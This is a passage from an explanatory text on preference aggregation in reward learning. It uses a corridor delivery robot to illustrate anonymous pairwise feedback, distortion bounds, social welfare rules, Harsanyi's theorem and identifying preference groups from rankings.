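*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any model in which the chance of choosing an option changes continuously with the difference in reward, as long as there are at least two options and two types of people. The algorithm fails because the answers are anonymous, so more data of the same kind does not help. In principle, having people score each option instead of comparing them would avoid the problem, because an ordinary least-squares fit would converge on the average score, 0.80 for fast and 0.84 for slow. This only works if one person's 0.8 means the same as another's.

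### Looking for disagreement

Even if a designer can't recover the average, it would help to know that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each option a spread of possible utilities instead of a single number. In the simpler version, the spread is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. For any two options a and b, the algorithm adjusts the curves until the chance that a random draw from a's curve exceeds one from b's matches the share of answers that favoured a. An option that divides people should end up with a wide curve.

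The method also gives a summary figure for a whole dataset, r², the share of the variation in utility that the options themselves account for. Hidden context accounts for the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset of chatbot comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons, but it fell to 0.53 when the two were combined, even though the algorithm was not told that the raters had followed two different instructions.

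They then used the spread to make decisions. Some prompts trick chatbots into harmful answers, and the ordinary pooled reward scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of these prompts. A second version of the method scored each answer by the low end of its spread. This cut the rate to 13.4%, but its accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. A robot that did the same would avoid trajectories that some people might hate, so it would go slowly in the corridor if it had learned the spreads correctly.

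That condition is harder to meet than the experiment suggests. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous answers don't allow a consistent estimate of how much the reward difference between two options varies from person to person. Their proof covers every method that minimises a total error over the data, which includes most practical ones. Distributional preference learning avoids this problem by assuming a shape for the spread, so the accuracy of its estimate depends on that assumption. If the robot has asked only about fast and slow, a 70.5% win rate is equally consistent with people in the building disagreeing and with all of them mildly preferring the same option, and no assumed shape can distinguish the two cases. A wide spread may also come from individuals who hesitate, because the method treats noise as hidden context too. The method is useful for flagging trajectories that some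 people may dislike, but somebody still has to find out who dislikes them.

### The winner depends on what people are shown

In an ordinary election, the voters all see the same candidates. In reward learning, the algorithm or its designers decide which options appear and how often, and the pooled reward depends on that choice. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three options and two equally common types of people:

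| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Option 2 has the highest average. With β = 1, it wins only 50.2% of comparisons with option 1, since each type strongly prefers its own favourite. Against option 3, however, option 1 wins 57.5% of comparisons, while option 2 wins 52.0%. Which option comes first in the pooled reward therefore depends on how often option 3 turns up. If option 3 makes up 2% of the options drawn for comparison, with the rest split evenly, option 2 comes first. If it makes up 4%, option 1 comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed and option 3 is nobody's favourite. The result holds even with unlimited answers, so it isn't caused by a shortage of data.

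Noise affects the ranking here, as it did in the corridor. When Shirali and colleagues showed all three options equally often and halved β, so that the same people answered less consistently, the order of options 1 and 2 flipped again, this time putting the option with the higher average ahead.

Middling options can also win. In another of their examples, a third of people strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium length. Long and short tie for the highest average reward, at 1.33 against 1 for medium. But medium wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each, so the pooled reward ranks it first. People's preferences about how close a robot should pass could follow the same pattern. A robot that maximises the pooled reward would then choose the middle distance every time, even though it wins by a tiny margin.

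Whether favoring a compromise is a fault depends on the case. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding breadth of acceptance over depth of support. In a shared corridor, the company may want its robot to keep a distance that few people object to. A compromise is less attractive when it serves nobody, such as when a robot stops halfway across a doorway.

To see whether this happens outside constructed examples, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated a reward for each answer among people of different political leanings, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough to change the ranking. These results suggest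 that a sizeable minority of rankings are unstable. They only roughly indicate how often the problem would arise with real queries, because the respondents were answering surveys and the researchers computed the comparisons from an assumed model of choice.

Adding near-duplicates can also change an option's share. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one option can shift the rewards of all the others. Trajectories vary continuously, so a motion planner can easily produce forty slow trips that differ by a few centimetres and only three fast ones. One published remedy gives less weight to options that closely resemble many others. The designer has to decide what makes two options similar, which for a robot could be their path, their speed, or how they feel to someone standing nearby.

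None of these results models how robots select queries, so applying them to a robot that picks its own is an inference. When a single person with stable preferences answers as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the choice of queries affects how quickly the robot learns but not what it eventually learns. When people disagree, the choice could affect both. A robot that maximises information gain shows some trajectories often and others never, and the early answers determine which. If the first dozen respondents were all waiting for lunch, the robot might soon treat the question of slowing down as settled and spend its remaining queries on finer distinctions between fast trips. It would then never ask later respondents the question on which they differ.

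Gölz and colleagues show that when an algorithm selects both members of a pair together, rather than drawing each separately, there is no limit to how much of the achievable average utility a pooled reward can lose. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots that shows new and highly ranked models more often. A robot that chooses queries to maximise information gain also selects both members of a pair together. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove that choosing queries adaptively does not remove the worst-case loss caused by anonymous answers. A designer could test whether query selection affects the learned reward by running the same simulated population through two selection methods and comparing the results. Asking everyone the same fixed, random set of queries would also provide a check,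 though some of those queries would teach the robot little.

### How much average utility is at stake

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the highest average utility that any choice could achieve by the average utility of the choice the method makes. Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, and a distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. In the corridor with β = 10, the ratio is 0.84 / 0.80, or 1.05, which is a small loss, but the worst case is much larger.

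If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person answers one query, every method that learns from the answers has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many options. This comes to 1.08 for β = 1 and about 5 for β = 10. It grows without limit as answers become more consistent.

The population behind this bound resembles a real accessibility problem. A robot might have many possible routes through a building, with β = 10. For 4.8% of people, one route has utility 1 and all the others 0, perhaps because the others block the ramp they depend on. For everyone else, that route has utility 0 and each of the others 0.01, so they hardly care which one the robot takes. The small group's strong preference and the large group's faint one cancel out exactly, so every route wins half of its comparisons with every other. The answers look as though nobody can tell the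 routes apart. No method can find the best route from these answers except by luck, even though its average utility is five times that of any other.

Gölz and colleagues prove that the pooled reward's distortion is at most the square of the expression above. This upper bound is 1.17 for β = 1 and 25 for β = 10. For large β, the distortion is at least roughly β, about twice the unavoidable minimum. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves that minimum. It chooses a lottery over options such that no other lottery wins more than half of comparisons against it. A robot using this method might take different routes at different times. But in the two-option corridor with β = 10, it would still choose fast every time, because fast wins the majority of comparisons.

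These figures apply when the algorithm is free to choose any option, which is the case closest to a robot that runs its highest-scoring trajectory. Developers of language models also restrict the trained model to stay close to a reference model, usually the one they started from. Gölz and colleagues found that under this restriction, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β.

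*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a large mismatch between the options people compare and those the reference model tends to produce. Its subtitle calls the standard method "a Decent Utilitarian Aligner", and Nika Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the one it replies to. The paper analyses a version of the training that caps the learned rewards. In a representative case, the distortion of this version grows in proportion to β times a measure of the mismatch, and when there is no mismatch the method comes within a constant factor of the best possible. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

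The reply removes the most alarming result, but the minimum still applies, and "decent" means close to the best that anonymous answers allow. The exponential case doesn't arise for many robots, because they have no reference model to stay near. It could matter for a robot that starts from a large pretrained model and then adjusts to people's feedback, especially if its queries show behaviours that it would rarely produce on its own.

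We also can't infer much about ordinary cases from worst cases. Shirali and colleagues trained a language model on answers from three simulated types of people, who liked long, short and medium-length texts. The pooled reward agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. When they instead asked all three types about each pair repeatedly until their answers agreed, and trained on the agreed answer, agreement with the average reward rose to 93.9%. If populations of robot users resemble this simulated one, pooling will usually give a reasonable ranking, and the errors will be concentrated where one group has much more at stake than another.

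### Asking the same person again

The minimum distortion assumes one answer per person, but robots can often collect more. In both of the buildings described earlier, fast wins 70.5% of comparisons. If everyone answers the same question twice, about 50% of people in the uniform building pick fast both times. In the divided building, 62% do, because most of the apparent inconsistency in the first round was disagreement between people. A second answer therefore makes it possible to tell the two buildings apart. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate how much people differ and partly correct the pooled fit. The dataset has to record which answers came from the same person, but it doesn't need names.

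How many repetitions does it take to rank options reliably by average utility? Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, answer this for chatbot rankings. Let p be the chance that a person picks fast over slow, and q = 1 − p the chance of the reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two utilities for this person is

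(1 / β) × [(p − q) + (p² − q²) / 2 + (p³ − q³) / 3 + …]

Because p and q add up to 1, the second term is half the first, and one answer per person is enough to estimate both. Repetitions matter from the third term on, because p³ is the chance of picking fast three times in a row, and estimating it takes three answers from the same person. The later terms shrink quickly, so the number of repetitions per person needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth.

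The obvious approach does much worse. It estimates each person's gap separately, keeps the estimate within the possible range, and averages the results. Someone whose true gap is at the top of the range can then be underestimated but never overestimated, and averaging over more people does not remove this bias, so the approach needs repetitions in proportion to 1/Δ². One of the better methods chooses the number of repetitions for each person at random, so that most people answer only once or twice and a few answer many times. In one set of simulations, the average stayed between 1 and 2.24.

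With β = 1, Aiyer and Shao's error bound gives 14 repetitions for a difference of 0.04, the one in the corridor, and 16 for a difference half that size. But the constant in this logarithmic bound depends on β. With β = 10, someone in the frightened minority picks fast about once in 22,000 answers. A person who has said "slow" fifty times in a row might have a gap of 0.5 or of 1, and only their rare "fast" answers can distinguish the two. If the designers used the series above, cut off after as many terms as there are repetitions, they would have to ask everyone the same question about 1,800 times before the average favoured slow. A better-calibrated method could need fewer repetitions, but people with strong, clear preferences would still be the hardest to measure this way.

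The result also depends on each repeated answer being independent, but people remember what they said a minute ago and tend to repeat it. A robot that works in the same building for months could space its questions out, while a website with passing visitors cannot. Aiyer and Shao note, for example, that an early Chatbot Arena dataset had fewer than three votes per user. However, if the questions are spaced out, a person's preferences may change between them.

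Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to learn how strongly people feel, such as timing their answers, since a slow reply may indicate that they value the options almost equally, and asking them to pick the best of three options. They also cite proofs that two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preferences in a population if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features. That assumption is standard in robotics, so this may be the most practical of these results for a designer who can ask each person only a few questions.

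Aiyer and Shao also assume that everyone shares the same β and that the algorithm knows it. Asking people the same questions again can't test this, because we can't tell β apart from the size of a person's rewards using their answers alone. Giving everyone the same β therefore assumes that people who answer more consistently have more at stake.

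## Weighing one person's preferences against another's

Suppose the office robot now records who gave each answer. Its designers can learn a separate reward function from each person's answers and then add the functions together. The total makes sense only if a point on one person's scale is worth as much as a point on another's, but comparisons between trajectories don't supply a common scale.

### Caring more or answering more carefully

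A person's answers don't determine where their reward scale starts or how large its units are. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that even when β is known, the answers reveal only differences in reward, so they would fit equally well if 10 were added to all of that person's scores. As with a single teacher, the answers also don't distinguish the size of the units from β.

The second gap can reverse a decision. Say Ana picks the slow trip 95% of the time and Ben picks the fast one 73% of the time:

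| | Gap if both have β = 1 | Gap if Ana has β = 3 and Ben has β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.94 towards slow | 0.98 towards slow |
| Ben | 0.99 towards fast | 1.99 towards fast |
| Total | 1.95 towards slow | 1.01 towards fast |

Both columns fit the answers perfectly. In the first, Ana's preference is about three times as strong as Ben's. In the second, Ana has a mild preference but answers decisively, while Ben's preference is twice as strong as hers but he answers carelessly.

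If everybody had the same reward, their answers would reveal who is more consistent, because any difference in consistency would come from β. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a model of this type, in which a teacher's consistency depends on personal characteristics and the algorithm estimates it together with the reward. This helps little in the corridor, where people want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a goal that the researchers already know.

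Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this remedy in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. To calibrate β, they tell a person what to aim for, collect answers, and choose the β that makes those answers most likely. They then use that β to learn an unknown reward. In simulations on a grid of coloured squares, they calibrated with four known rewards and five queries for each. When the simulated people answered noisily, the rewards learned with the fitted β were much better than those learned with the usual default of 1, and almost as good as those learned with the true β.

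They also found that guessing β too high does more harm than guessing it too low. When a person makes a mistake, the probability the model gives to that answer under the person's true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. The robot therefore becomes confident in the wrong reward. A low guess mostly makes the robot learn more cautiously.

Ghosal and colleagues' study with real people had only seven participants. Calibration helped when participants gave demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference to comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. Participants pursued assigned goals, so the study didn't test whether people are as consistent about their own preferences. The researchers acknowledge that they assume one can "incept" a goal into a person's head, and that this may be hard in some settings.

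If the consistency carries over, calibration could show that Ben is careless and let the designers correct for it. It would express both people's gaps in points from the calibration game. The designers would still have to treat a point as worth the same to Ana and Ben, though neither had anything to gain or lose in the game.

### Giving everyone the same scale

Designers can also skip the measurement and rescale everyone's reward to a standard size. This is harmless when the robot learns from one person, as with Bıyık and Sadigh's cap on the weights, but with several people the choice of standard size determines how much influence each person has.

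In the corridor example, 80% of people gave the fast trip 1 and the slow trip 0.8, while the other 20% gave them 0 and 1. If the designers rescale each person's scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1, the majority's score for the slow trip drops from 0.8 to 0. The averages become 0.8 for fast and 0.2 for slow, and the robot speeds up. With two options, adding rescaled rewards is the same as taking a majority vote, so a person who fears being knocked over has exactly as much influence as a person who would like their soup slightly warmer.

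Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) list several derivations of it in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Its appeal is that everyone gets an equal say, so nobody gains influence by having a wider range of scores. The objection is that people with unequal stakes should not have equal influence. Both are views about equality, and a designer who rescales the weights for numerical convenience adopts the first.

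Another approach ties people's scales together at extreme options. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) derives equal weights for everyone by assuming that each person has an extreme option outside the menu and that these extremes are comparable. For the robot, the extreme might be a collision. Someone would then have to judge whether collisions are comparable across people, since the same bump could bruise one person and break another's hip.

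### Sum, minimum and product

A social welfare function combines several people's utilities into one score for the group. The utilitarian rule adds the utilities, the egalitarian rule takes the lowest one, and the Nash rule multiplies them. Suppose two office workers and a colleague who walks with a stick give these scores, in that order, to three trajectories:

| Trajectory | Scores | Sum | Minimum | Product |
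|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 2 | **22** | 2 | 200 |
| Q | 5, 5, 5 | 15 | **5** | 125 |
| R | 8, 8, 4 | 20 | 4 | **256** |

Maximizing the sum selects P, which leaves the third person with almost nothing. Maximizing the minimum selects Q, which gives each of the others five points fewer than P does, and it would still select Q if they got fifty fewer. Maximizing the product selects R, because adding a point to a low score raises the product more than adding a point to a high one, but the high scores still count.

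Now change only the numbers that represent the third person's preferences. Neither change below affects which trajectory that person prefers, or whether one gap is larger than another:

| Third person's scores | Sum picks | Minimum picks | Product picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 4 | P | Q | R |
| Multiplied by 5: 10, 25, 20 | R | P | R |
| Increased by 10: 12, 15, 14 | P | P | P |

The sum, minimum and product rules require different information about people's scores. The sum requires comparable differences, so that one person's gain of two points can offset another's loss of two. The minimum requires comparable levels, because it depends on who is worst off. The product requires a meaningful zero for each person, because adding a constant to one person's scores can change how the options rank. Rescaling doesn't affect the ranking, since multiplying one person's scores by 5 multiplies every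 product by 5.

Rescaling each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 would remove the effect of the factor of five, and P would win in both cases. But the result would then depend on which trajectories are included. For example, a trajectory S with scores 0, 0 and 5 would be worse than Q for the first two people and no better for the third, so nobody would choose it. Adding S would still lower the bottom of the office workers' scales, which would narrow the rescaled gap between P and R for them. R would then beat P by 2.27 to 2.

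In bargaining theory, where the Nash rule originates, zero is what each person gets if there is no agreement. For the office robot, no agreement could mean that it stays in its dock. A robot could learn this zero by including the dock as an option in its ordinary queries, and then multiply people's gains over it. This would avoid comparing one person's units with another's, as long as everyone gains. But a pedestrian who would rather have no robot at all has a negative gain from every trajectory, and multiplying two such pedestrians' gains gives a positive number. The designers must either leave these people out of the product or let each of them keep the robot in its dock.

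### Harsanyi's argument for adding

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for a weighted sum. It concerns lotteries, such as an 80% chance that lunch arrives in two minutes and a 20% chance that the robot gets stuck at the lift. There are three premises:

1. Each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory. One part of this is independence, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains in plain terms: if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of a third prospect to both doesn't change which is better.
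2. The group's ranking of lotteries, which the robot would follow, also obeys expected utility theory.
3. The group's ranking respects unanimity, a condition known as the Pareto principle. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, the group does too.

It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities U, with positive weights a and a constant b:

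W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

The proof starts from the third premise, which implies that the group is indifferent between two lotteries if each person has the same expected utility under both. The group's score can therefore depend only on the list of individual utilities. The first two premises imply that a coin toss between two trajectories scores exactly halfway between them, both for each person and for the group. A rule that preserves halfway points in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and unanimity makes the weights positive.

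The premises need not hold exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the group's utility stays close to a weighted sum of individual utilities when the Pareto principle is violated slightly. A critic therefore needs a substantial reason to reject a premise.

The theorem gives designers a reason to add people's utilities, but it doesn't determine the weights, so they still have to compare people. If they multiply the third person's utilities by 5 and divide that person's weight by 5, they get the same ranking. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that the argument therefore establishes at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis or rest on value judgements, depending on how much factual information was available about the people concerned.

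Another objection is that the utilities in the theorem may not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose someone prefers a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to a certain $500. Expected utility theory then assigns a larger increase in utility to the step from $500 to $1,000 than to the step from nothing to $500. This difference only reflects the person's willingness to gamble, and doesn't show that the second $500 matters more to them. The criticism comes from Amartya Sen. As Weymark (2005) summarises it in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, expected utility theory only ranks lotteries, while utilitarianism needs the sizes of differences in utility to be meaningful.

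Greaves defends Harsanyi. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't refer to one precise numerical scale, so there was no separate quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with his utilities. She thinks he was entitled to make the idea precise and then ask whether utilitarianism was true. Mongin and Pivato agree with Harsanyi's critics that the theorem alone doesn't establish that these utilities measure well-being, but they point out that extra axioms can. They also note that some critics conclude that the utilities don't measure well-being merely because they might not.

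Learned rewards may not be on the same scale as the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem. Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, while the Bradley–Terry model infers rewards from how consistently people choose between options with guaranteed outcomes. Someone might very consistently prefer a slow trip to a fast one and still accept a sizeable risk of a fast one. Designers who want to use Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding learned rewards should therefore include some gambles among the queries, such as a choice between a guaranteed medium-speed trip and a coin toss between fast and slow, and check whether the learned reward predicts the answers.

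The second premise has also been criticized on grounds of fairness. Mongin and Pivato describe an example by the economist Peter Diamond that can be adapted to a nursing home with two residents and one exercise session. The home can give the session to the first resident or toss a coin for it. With equal weights, the two options have the same total and so rank equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second resident a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that groups should meet the same standards of rationality as individuals. Sen objected that the example calls those very standards into question.

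Egalitarians face a related choice between equal chances and equal results. Suppose each session is worth one point and there are four a week. One schedule always gives the first resident three sessions and the second resident one. Another gives all four to the winner of a coin toss. The coin toss gives each resident an expected two points, but the week's result is always more unequal, at four points to zero instead of three to one.

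### Which rules comparison data can support

In work on language models, Shirali and colleagues arrive at weighted sums with a different argument. They assume that the designers know how each type of person answers every possible comparison, and prove that, under weak technical conditions, weighted sums are then the only rules that give a definite ranking.

The proof starts from the fact that people's answers don't determine the constant added to their scores. Adding 10 to all of the third person's scores contradicts none of the answers, so a well-defined rule must rank the trajectories the same way before and after the shift. The minimum and the product fail this test in the table above, where the shift changed their choice to P. A weighted sum passes because the shift adds the same amount to every trajectory's total. When the possible scores are varied enough, no other rule passes for every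 combination of scores and shifts.

This result shows that someone who wants to help the worst-off person can't tell who that is from comparisons alone. They could also ask people how they are doing, or find out who has trouble walking. The result therefore doesn't count against egalitarian ethics. If a rule needs more information, that may be a reason to collect it instead of dropping the rule.

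The proof also assumes that the same choice curve applies to everyone, which amounts to a shared β. Without that assumption, the designers could multiply the third person's scores by 5 without contradicting any answer, and the sum would switch from P to R. The same reasoning would then rule out every weighted sum that gives weight to more than one person. The average is well defined here only because assuming a shared β makes people's units comparable.

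The proof covers only rules that score a trajectory from people's rewards for that trajectory alone. Shirali and colleagues note that it doesn't cover the Borda count, which also uses the rewards of the other options. An egalitarian rule can be exempt for the same reason. Suppose that leaving the robot in its dock scores 4, 4 and 1, and that the rule maximises the smallest gain over the dock. The smallest gain is 1 for P, 1 for Q and 3 for R, so the rule picks R. Adding 10 to all the third person's scores, including the one for the dock, doesn't change that choice. But this kind of egalitarianism equalises what the robot adds to people's lives and ignores how well off they were without it. That may be enough for a delivery robot. In a nursing home, the rule would count a resident in constant pain as well served if the robot helped her slightly more than it helped her healthy neighbour.

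### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. According to Mongin and Pivato, if two people differ in both their values and the probabilities they assign, but agree on how to rank at least one pair of prospects, no group ranking can both obey expected utility theory and respect all their unanimous preferences.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2017) keeps the respect for unanimity but drops the fixed weights. He asks how a couple who buy a domestic robot together should have it settle conflicts between them. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) present the same result with a simple example in which Alice and Bob's robot will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is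 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet, even though neither cares about the colour. No robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum can give both of them an expected 27.

Critch proved that an arrangement is efficient by the people's own lights, meaning that no other arrangement would be better for one of them without being worse for the other, only if the robot weights each person's utility like this:

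priority now = starting weight × probability that this person gave to what the robot has since observed

With equal starting weights, a red cake gives Alice a priority of 0.45 and Bob 0.05. Because that ratio is nine to one, the robot gives Alice the whole cake. If they had been only 60% sure of the color, the ratio would have been 1.5 to one, and the robot would have split the cake. Both would want the split in that case, since a 60% chance of 30 is worth only 18, less than a guaranteed share.

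The robot also uses each person's beliefs to judge what is good for that person. The proof assumes that the people know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they settle the robot's policy in advance.

In the exercise case, the effect would build up over time. Suppose the carer expects 80% of long sessions to be painless and the patient expects 60%. After ten sessions, eight of them painless, the carer's preferences would have about 2.5 times the priority of the patient's. After a hundred sessions at the same rate, the ratio would exceed 9,000 to one. A patient whose original beliefs allowed for learning from experience would lose much less priority. Because the carer was right about the pain, she would also get her way on how much a quiet afternoon is worth.

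Two companies that share a warehouse robot might well accept such an arrangement, and so might a couple who enjoy betting. They agree to it knowingly, each expects to gain, and either could refuse. But the loser has a reason to back out once the result is known, and Critch and Russell say that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract. Critch also warns that people may misreport their beliefs, and that an efficient deal isn't necessarily fair, since a robot that served only Alice would also be efficient.

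An outsider might object even to the cake bet, because it produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while splitting the cake would have produced 40. Alice and Bob agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour, which Mongin and Pivato call spurious unanimity. The couple can fairly reply that the cake is theirs, so the decision is too.

The patient has much better grounds for refusing, because she would be betting her say over her own body on her skill at forecasting. A pedestrian never made a deal. In both cases, it would be more acceptable for the robot to use the better forecaster's predictions without changing anyone's weight. By the standard of Critch's theorem, that can be inefficient, since the worse forecaster would have expected to do better under the bet.

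## Separate rewards for different people

Designers who add people's rewards together need a common scale, but they could instead keep the rewards separate. Suppose Ana and Ben each have their own robot, and each robot learns a personal reward, which is a reward function fitted to one person's answers. Each robot serves only one person, so nobody has to decide whether a point is worth the same to Ana and Ben. If the designers multiplied all of Ben's scores by 5, both robots would behave as before.

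The gains from separate rewards can be large. In the corridor example, the best single speed gave people an average utility of 0.84. With their own speeds, everyone would get 1, including the 20% whom a fast robot frightens. Separate rewards also give a person with unusual tastes as much influence over her own robot as anybody else has over theirs. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that puts away the dishes. Households organise their kitchens differently, and a compromise between two households' arrangements would probably suit neither.

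Separate rewards work only under three conditions, any of which can fail. The robot must be able to tell whose preferences it is learning, it must get enough answers from that person, and its behaviour must not matter much to anyone else.

### Finding groups in anonymous answers

A company may have thousands of old answers and no record of who gave them. If each answer only compares two options, the company may be unable to detect groups of like-minded people at all, and so be unable to fit a separate reward to each group.

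Suppose half the people in a building give fast, medium and slow trips rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other half give them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, 73% of the first half and 27% of the second pick fast over medium, which makes 50% overall. Every other pair also splits evenly, because the Bradley–Terry curve is symmetric and the two groups have opposite preferences. People who didn't care about speed would produce the same even splits. A reward learned from the pooled answers would therefore be equal for all three speeds, and the robot would choose one arbitrarily even though everyone cares about speed.

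The groups don't have to be exact opposites. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, a paper on language models, give an example with four options. It carries over to a robot that can pass people on the left or the right, at a distance or close up:

| | Half the people, best to worst | The other half, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Building 1 | distant left, distant right, close left, close right | distant right, distant left, close right, close left |
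| Building 2 | distant left, distant right, close right, close left | distant right, distant left, close left, close right |

People in both buildings split the same way on every pairwise question. But people in building 1 want the robot on the same side close up as at a distance, while people in building 2 want it on the opposite side. Suppose a robot learns a user's preferred side from distant passes and then meets that user in a narrow corridor. If it assumes that everyone follows the building 1 pattern, it will choose the wrong side for everyone in building 2. Asking people to rank any three of the four options doesn't distinguish the buildings, but asking them to rank all four does.

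These examples show that pairwise answers can fail, not that they usually do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, proved that if a population consists of two Bradley–Terry groups and there are at least five options, unlimited anonymous pairwise answers determine both groups' rewards in all but a negligible set of cases. Counting suggests why four options are too few. With four options, each group has three unknown reward differences, and the groups' relative size is also unknown, so there are seven unknowns but only six pairs. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten pairs.

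The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability, unlike strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions. Two equal groups with opposite tastes are one of the exceptions. Exact opposites may be rare, but a population close to an exception gives almost the same answers as a quite different population, so telling the two apart could take far more answers than a robot will ever collect. The theorem also assumes exactly two groups. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on simulated answers from two, three or four groups. When the model learned from pairwise comparisons, it sorted the answers no better than chance when there were three or four groups.

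### Why rankings help

A ranking records several choices by the same person. The usual model, Plackett–Luce, extends Bradley–Terry by assuming that the person picks the best trajectory, then the best of those remaining, and so on. At each step, a higher reward makes a trajectory more likely to be picked. In the building with opposite tastes, 51% of rankings would be either fast, medium, slow or the reverse, compared with 33% in the indifferent building.

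How long do the rankings need to be? Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved a condition that Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, extended to robots that choose which trajectories to show:

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

Here M is the number of groups, K is the number of trajectories in each ranking, the brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. If the condition holds, an unlimited number of rankings determines the groups' rewards and sizes, again with negligible exceptions. For K = 6 the right-hand side is 2! = 2, so rankings of six trajectories suffice for two groups. Rankings of eight suffice for up to six.

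The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two groups can be identified if people name their top three, in order, out of four or more options. But Li and colleagues adapt a proof that when K is at most 2M − 1, some populations with different groups give identical rankings. Rankings of three options are therefore too short to identify two groups in every case.

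Li and colleagues also lengthen rankings without asking people more questions. They generate extra chatbot responses and rank them below all the ones people saw. A robot could add clumsy, randomly generated trajectories to the bottom of every ranking in the same way. This assumes that everyone would dislike them, which is risky when the goal is to find where people disagree. A slow, meandering trip might look like a failure to most people but be the favourite of someone who is afraid of being hit.

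Myers and colleagues tried rankings with a real robot arm, which had to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf was for fruit but already full, so other fruit might fall off. The top shelf had some room but usually held cooked meals, and the bottom one had plenty of room but held toys. The researchers filmed the robot carrying out 351 trajectories and showed the clips online to 26 people, who took part in pairs. For each query, one randomly chosen member of the pair ranked six clips, and the algorithm had no record of which member it was.

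Each pair answered 15 queries chosen by information gain, 15 chosen at random, and 10 more that tested how well the learned rewards predicted new rankings. With the information-gain queries, the robot needed about 10% less data to predict as well as it did after all 15 random ones. Both methods ended up with similar accuracy, so the difference may be small because the task was easy. The researchers had told participants that there was no correct shelf, so this study measured the participants' own preferences, unlike studies that assigned people an aim.

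The evidence that two rewards are better than one came mainly from simulation. With 100 simulated pairs of people, the typical error of a single learned reward barely changed as more rankings were added, while the error of a model with two rewards fell. The designers have to set the number of groups in advance, but guessing too high may do little harm. In a simulation with five true groups, models that assumed three, five or seven groups worked, and only the model that assumed one group did significantly worse.

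In this model, one person's answers can belong to more than one group. Myers and colleagues point out that a usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry, and the algorithm could assign that driver's answers to two different rewards. The algorithm also learns each group's reward without learning which group a new user belongs to.

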